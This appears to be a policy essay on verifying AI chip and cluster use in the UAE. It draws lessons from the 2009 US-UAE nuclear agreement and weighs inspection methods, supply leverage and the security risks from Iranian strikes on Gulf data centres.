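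The most promising way to inspect a company's secret model is to have a computer test it and give the inspectors only a pass or fail result. With "confidential computing", a security feature that some AI chips already have, the company supplies its model and the inspectors supply their test, both encrypted, to a program that both sides have approved. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's material, then issues a signed result.

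A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, while a model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits. A thousand such answers could therefore leak no more than about one part in eight billion of the model. A single bit can still be sensitive, for example if the question is whether the armed forces used the cluster last month, so the host would want to approve the kinds of question in advance. But if the host saw the exact tests, it could prepare a model to pass them.

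In at least one pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used confidential computing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model. All three were cooperating, which is much easier than checking a state that might be cheating. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in confidential computing technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD.

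If neither side trusts the chips, they could build a small "trusted cluster" for the tests. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers so they could trust the results. The host would control the building and everything that left it to ensure that only the agreed answer got out. Baker and colleagues consider this more realistic than securing millions of existing chips, but states would first have to build such clusters and let experts attack them.

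Both methods also need a precise rule to test. Inspectors can give a clear yes or no on whether the number of fuel assemblies matches the books, but not on whether an AI model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat writing good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it might not be a very good measure of danger.

Until the technology improves, staff may be the best source of information about what a cluster has been doing. Baker and colleagues propose confidential interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which needs new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff, and that many people would find it hard to keep a violation secret. But a state could use a smaller, more carefully chosen team, and it will probably need fewer people as AI does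 more of the work. Interviews would also go beyond what the UAE accepted for its reactors.

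## Why might the UAE refuse for AI what it accepted for nuclear power, and what terms could change that?

The UAE might refuse even an inspection system that revealed nothing except its verdict. AI matters far more to the country than enrichment ever did, American companies are due to run most of the computers, and Iranian attacks damaged data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Negotiators could meet some of these objections with contract terms, including several worth adapting from the 2009 nuclear agreement.

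### More to lose

The UAE had no enrichment program when it agreed to forgo enrichment, but it is relying heavily on AI to make its economy less dependent on oil. Emirati strategists told CSIS researchers who visited in late 2024 that they wanted AI to produce 20% of non-oil GDP by 2031. The national AI strategy projects that AI will contribute $91 billion by then. The Emirati embassy helped arrange some of the meetings, so the researchers may have heard a polished version, but the spending is real. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus at $30 billion. At that rate, the planned five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion, more than seven times the price of Barakah.

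G42 is also closer to the state's secrets than a power company is. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. According to CSIS, G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm involved in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. The nuclear agreement bans any military use of what the United States supplies, so inspectors at Barakah should never come across military work. By contrast, the July 2026 chip rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence.

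The importance of AI to the UAE probably makes its government more willing to let someone count its chips and less willing to let anyone examine its models or customers. A defender of the nuclear precedent could argue that the more the UAE wants chips, the more inspection it should accept in return, since nobody would be asking it to give up AI and it already opens Barakah, which it values highly, to the IAEA. That argument is about half right, because the UAE values Barakah for its electricity, which inspectors can't take away or copy.

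The terms of an AI agreement could reflect that difference. Article 10 of the nuclear agreement requires safeguards to avoid "hampering, delay or undue interference" in nuclear activities, and an AI agreement could include the same protection for computing. It could set no limit on the number of chips. It could also let the government keep inspectors away from the contents of military clusters while still requiring it to declare the chips in them. But without a cap on the share of computing that is exempt, the UAE could label any cluster it didn't want inspected as military.

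### Whose computers?

About 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year in the May 2025 deal would go to American companies, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). The Emirati government could let inspectors into a data center run by Microsoft or Oracle, but it could not hand over records or encryption keys that it does not have. The companies have promised their customers confidentiality. The US government might also object to an international body examining American models.

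The same arrangement helps an American inspector, since the US government can order American companies to cooperate. An international inspector would need the consent of the UAE, the United States and the operator. The simplest way to get all three is to make inspection a condition of both the lease and the export licence, so that every tenant agrees to it before moving in.

There may still be time to negotiate terms for the campus. OpenAI was to be its first tenant and eventually take 20% of its capacity, but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds are said to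 be discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Because OpenAI wants Emirati money and the campus's landlord wants tenants, both have reasons to settle difficult terms now.

G42's data centres abroad also raise the question of which sites an AI agreement would cover. The nuclear agreement requires safeguards on activities under Emirati control "anywhere", which has mattered little because all the country's reactors are at home. But in 2025 G42's cloud subsidiary was running a 10-megawatt data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and had a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York, with sites planned in France and Italy, according to Patel and colleagues. A similar clause for AI would oblige G42 to declare all of these sites, although inspectors would need the host countries' permission to visit.

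### An inspector that is also a competitor

When the UAE signed the Additional Protocol in 2009, dozens of states had already accepted the same standard text, and the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear sites for decades. No treaty in force obliges a state to open its AI clusters, and no international agency has the mandate or staff to inspect them, so any inspector the UAE admitted to its clusters today would probably be American.

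American cloud companies compete with G42 for customers across the Middle East, Africa and Asia. An American official who learned the names of G42's customers and how much of its computing capacity was idle could do the company real harm, even without seeing any model weights. The United States would also be the supplier, the inspector and the judge of compliance.

The nuclear agreement eased that last problem. Before punishing the UAE for breaking its safeguards obligations, the United States must give "due consideration" to whether the IAEA's Board has taken measures against the UAE. If the complaint is about the physical protection of nuclear material, the United States must consider the findings of any IAEA expert mission that either side has requested. Neither rule binds the United States to the IAEA's view, but both give an outside body a role that nobody outside the two governments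 has for chips.

Emirati officials may mind American oversight less than this suggests. CSIS found that they accepted the security reasons for export controls. They were frustrated mainly by how Washington applied the controls and by the category it had put the UAE in. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, said in 2025 that preventing diversion required only sending "someone to a datacenter" to count the server racks. No Emirati official seems to have objected in public.

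Several terms would make an American inspector easier to accept:

- Reports would contain only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the count matched the declaration.
- Washington would repeat its 2009 promise not to use its rights for commercial advantage.
- Inspectors would not work for G42's competitors for several years afterwards.
- The UAE could reject individual inspectors, but not unreasonably, as in the fallback safeguards.

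Negotiators could also reverse the order of safeguards in the nuclear agreement, under which American inspectors step in if the IAEA stops its work. An AI agreement could start with American inspectors and commit both governments to hand inspections over to an international agency once one exists. Abu Dhabi could then present the American role as temporary, even if it lasted a long time.

### Would the United States accept the same checks?

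The United States has never accepted the nuclear inspections that it asks of others. As one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, it has no obligation to accept safeguards, but it voluntarily offers some of its civilian facilities for inspection. Its Additional Protocol entered into force in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed. Unlike the UAE's protocol, it lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and decide which activities those are.

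The 2009 agreement is less even-handed than it looks. Article 10 places any nuclear material that the UAE sends to the United States under America's arrangements with the IAEA, including America's Additional Protocol, but the UAE had no such material to send.

Washington would probably be at least as protective of AI. American companies own many of the world's largest clusters and most valuable models, and some of these companies do classified work. No administration appears to have offered foreign inspectors access to the clusters or models. An Emirati negotiator could fairly ask why the UAE, a smaller AI power, should accept inspections first.

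One reason the UAE might refuse is that accepting one-sided inspection of AI now could look like accepting second-class status. The nuclear rules it accepted in 2009 were also unequal, but almost every state without nuclear weapons accepted unequal rules, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had separated the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from the rest decades earlier. No such division exists yet for AI, and the UAE hopes to be among the leading states when one is made.

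The United States has opened sensitive sites when a dangerous rival did the same. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how Washington and Moscow declared their treaty-limited weapons and checked each other's declarations on site. The UAE has nothing comparable to offer in exchange for access to American clusters, but China might. If the United States accepts inspectors, it will most likely be as part of a deal with Beijing. The UAE could join such a system and lose much less pride than if it were the only country inspected.

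As a smaller step in the meantime, the two governments could agree that whatever checks applied to G42's clusters in Abu Dhabi would also apply to those it runs in Texas and New York, with the same inspectors and rules. The United States would give up very little, since the operator is Emirati, but it would concede that clusters on American soil are not exempt in principle.

### Chips and bargaining power

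In 2009 the UAE could choose between reactors from several countries, and the United States had only indirect leverage over the Korean design the UAE picked. American leverage over chips looked stronger. Patel and colleagues judged in May 2025 that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, lacked the capacity to sell its Ascend AI chips outside China. The US Commerce Department had just announced that using those chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

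The possibility of Chinese supply still helped the UAE. According to Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*, the Biden administration turned down a similar five-gigawatt cluster that Sheikh Tahnoun pitched in 2024. Trump officials worried that the UAE would try Chinese alternatives if they kept refusing, although Huawei had not yet exported any AI chips. The UAE got its campus in 2025.

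The UAE has maintained reasonably good ties with China. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft staff saw workers removing Huawei equipment. But G42's Chinese investments reportedly moved to Lunate, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, and the state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei. China was the UAE's largest trading partner in 2023, with $82 billion in non-oil trade.

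Actually switching to Chinese chips would currently do the UAE more harm than good, because the country could lose Nvidia's chips, its American tenants and some of the goodwill it has built over years. Still, the threat to switch worked once without anyone carrying it out, and it will become more credible if Chinese chips improve. CSET similarly argues that the timing of American partnerships in the Gulf is critical.

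Washington weakened its leverage further in July 2026, when it exempted G42 and most other large buyers from licensing. It should regain some of that leverage because chips age much faster than reactors, which last 60 years and can run on fuel from several countries. If a cluster's chips last five years and the operator replaces a fifth of them each year, a halt in shipments would leave the cluster with 20% fewer chips after one year and 40% fewer after two, while competitors bought faster models.

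The UAE's dependence gives it reason to want firmer promises than it got in 2009. After the May 2025 deals, Just Security said American sceptics might try to slow licences, add monitoring conditions or even reopen whole agreements. The Middle East Institute has pressed Washington to set a clear timetable for delivering chips after approval, since chips that arrive late earn much less. Trading inspection rights for guaranteed deliveries would give each side something it lacks, and is probably the most promising deal available.

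### Data centres as targets

The war with Iran gave the UAE a new reason to keep its AI sites secret. The attacks of March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir sites, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report. Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July. In mid-September Amazon still could not restore that facility or one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

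An inspection agreement would require the UAE to declare where its clusters are, and a leaked declaration could become a target list. Governments have taken that risk before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target and showed it on a map. The site's location, near the Al Dhafra air base, was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the map was correct. Declaring a site that large to an inspectorate would therefore tell Iran little it didn't already know.

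Reuters' sources say the UAE now expects to spread most of the project across smaller sites around the country, with some underground and the most sensitive, such as those for military data, possibly inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the UAE will be paying a great deal to make its clusters harder to find and hit just as inspectors ask for a list of their locations. Floor plans showing cooling and backup power might be even more useful to an attacker than addresses.

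The UAE could give inspectors a list of its sites with each address replaced by a hash. Each hash would be computed from the address and some random digits, so that nobody could find the address by trying every possibility. The inspectors would pick one hash, and the UAE would then reveal the address and digits behind it. The inspectors could check that these produced the same hash, so the UAE could not substitute a different site after seeing their choice. This would keep the other addresses secret, but it would not prove that the list was complete.

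India and Pakistan offer another model. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Iran seems unlikely to sign such a pledge for Gulf data centres soon. It defended the July strike by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise blames Washington for making these facilities serve its military.

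That argument gives the UAE a possible reason to want inspectors. If a neutral body certified that a cluster did no military work, Iran would have a weaker excuse for bombing it. American inspectors could strengthen that excuse by making the site look like an American installation. But many of the sites could not honestly earn the certificate. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that "data centers could be storing military-relevant data" while also serving commercial customers.

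### The 2009 agreement rewritten for chips

A negotiator could keep most of the nuclear agreement's structure, but not the renunciation in Article 7. The UAE would not accept a ban on training models, and nobody in Washington is asking for one.

| 2009 nuclear term | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force before US export licences | Inspection rights in force, and a first count finished, before large deliveries | G42 needs no licence until April 2027 |
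| US to "endeavor" to ensure fuel supply | A delivery schedule that Washington may suspend only for listed breaches | A later president or Congress could override it |
| Terms no worse than a neighbour's | The same inspections for every Gulf buyer, with an automatic change if one gets easier terms | Saudi Arabia and others would have to agree |
| US inspectors if the IAEA stops | A named substitute if the main inspector leaves | No international agency exists |
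| Duties that last while supplied items remain | Duties that also cover models trained on supplied chips | Anyone can copy a model |
| US right to reclaim what it supplied | US right to reclaim or disable supplied chips | Chips have many owners, and trained models stay behind |

The sequence in the first row mattered most in 2009, and it would be the hardest to restore. The best opportunity comes on 6 April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. Washington wouldn't have to halt all sales before or after that date. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment thought that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would carry manageable risk, if the main concern was keeping the most advanced AI development in the United States. The United States could ship a first delivery of 30,000 chips, about four months of G42's reported quota, while inspectors prepared, and hold back the rest until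 they had finished their first count. But Carnegie pointed out that even a delivery of that size would be enough for some worrying uses, such as modelling nuclear weapons.

An AI agreement would need a stronger equal-terms clause. The clause in the 2009 nuclear agreement entitles the UAE to information and talks, which guarantees little, as the Saudi agreement is about to show. An automatic clause would relax the UAE's inspections as soon as Washington sold chips to a neighbour on looser terms. That would protect the UAE better, but one lenient deal with another Gulf buyer could then loosen inspections across the region. Washington might prefer a clause that cut off the neighbour's chip supply until the neighbour accepted the UAE's stricter terms.

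Duties that continue after the contract ends would expire sooner for chips than for reactors if they were tied to the hardware. At Barakah, a single American pump could keep the enrichment ban in force for decades. Chips delivered in 2027 may be scrap by 2033, so their duties would lapse within a few years unless the UAE kept buying. The models trained on those chips could stay in use for longer, and copies could be anywhere. An agreement could require G42 to keep sealed records of its largest training runs for ten years or so. Inspectors could ask to check them if a serious question came up later.

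An AI deal would also have a weaker legal basis. In 2009 American negotiators could point the UAE to section 123, which required many of their terms. No similar statute covers chips, and the rule that freed G42 from licences came from a bureau of the Commerce Department. Since one administration's promise may not bind the next, Abu Dhabi might want Congress to approve any deal that gave inspectors lasting access in return for a supply of chips.

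### Published proposals

Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement is the closest published equivalent of the nuclear system. Member states would regulate their own largest training runs, and the agency would certify that each state's rules met a common standard. The agency would start with joint testing of models and work up to monitoring compliance, trying out data centre inspections only in the final stage. It would also share the benefits of AI among its members, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

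Parts of this should suit the UAE. The agency would rely heavily on national regulators, and the UAE set up a respected nuclear regulator within a few years of deciding to buy reactors. The United States would have to meet the same standard, which would ease the objection about reciprocity.

The scheme's weak point is its penalty for states that stay outside. Belfield would deny them chips, but Carnegie doubts that tight chip limits are practical when buyers can use large clusters remotely. The United States has also shown that it will supply a favoured partner without any such certificate. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if developers could spread training across many sites or train powerful models with far less computing. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need a five-gigawatt data centre, which is the planned size of the Abu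 Dhabi campus. If the UAE splits that campus up to protect it from missiles, it will have a strong incentive to learn how to train across several sites.

Baker is more interested in how states come to accept inspection at all. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. He advises building a limited system first and leaving room to strengthen it. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

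There are also historical reasons not to start small. Governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's first, weak system only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. A weak first agreement can also become the limit of what a state will accept, as may happen with Saudi Arabia's covered sites. Baker himself thinks governments are probably less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they treat AI security as a lower priority, though he says this difference might shrink as the risks become more pressing.

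Other writers propose using the Gulf deals themselves. CSET sees them as a way to build transparency and accountability into AI infrastructure, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that they could align Gulf technology with American goals. Patel and colleagues call for unannounced inspections, because someone with physical access to a chip could fake the location it reports. All of these ideas depend on Washington withholding something, so they were more practical before July 2026. The most demanding proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would monitor clusters as small as 16 chips and require far more of the UAE than the Additional Protocol does.

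### Three designs

These proposals follow roughly three designs. American officials could check chips at American-supplied sites. Chips and attached devices could report remotely on where they are and, eventually, what they compute. Or an international body could inspect the whole country, including undeclared sites. The table compares these designs with the conditions under which the UAE consented in 2009.

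| Condition in 2009 | US checks at US-supplied sites | Remote verification through hardware | Country-wide international inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UAE gave up nothing it had or planned | Mostly met | Met for location, doubtful for use | Not met |
| It could buy what it needed from several suppliers | Not met | Not met | Not met at present |
| The supplier set terms before shipping | Possible again from April 2027 | Possible for new chips | Only if chip-making countries act together |
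| It wanted American protection and favour | Met | Met if Washington asks | Only if Washington backs it |
| It had a reputation to repair | Partly, over China | Partly, over China | Barely |
| Inspectors would see little it wanted secret | Met for counting chips | Depends on unproven technology | Not met |
| It had an assurance of equal terms | Needs a clause | Met if every exported chip has the feature | Met if its neighbours join |

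The nuclear record best supports the view that the UAE would accept American checks on the number and location of chips. As in the nuclear deal, the UAE would accept a supplier's conditions at known sites in return for technology it badly wanted, and inspectors would count objects without learning much else. The main weakness in this evidence is that the UAE accepted American inspectors only as a fallback in 2009. Its dealings over chips since 2024 partly offset that weakness, because it has agreed to report to Washington and has offered more. Like the covered-site model, however, such checks would miss anything built elsewhere.

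The evidence on whether the UAE would accept remote verification is mixed. The UAE lets the IAEA keep cameras and seals at Barakah, which suggests that it would tolerate devices that confirm where chips are. If Congress required location checks on every exported chip, the UAE could accept them simply by continuing to buy chips, and its neighbours would be under the same rule. Equipment that recorded what the chips computed would be much more intrusive than a camera above a fuel pool, and someone would also have to visit to check it for tampering.

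Country-wide international inspection most resembles the Additional Protocol, but it is also the arrangement for which the UAE's nuclear record is the weakest evidence that the country would agree. When the UAE gave the IAEA the right to seek access anywhere in the country, it had no nuclear secrets and could expect few requests. An AI inspectorate with the same right could ask to enter a military cluster inside a mountain, in a country that Iran had recently attacked, and its questions would concern work that the government wants to hide.
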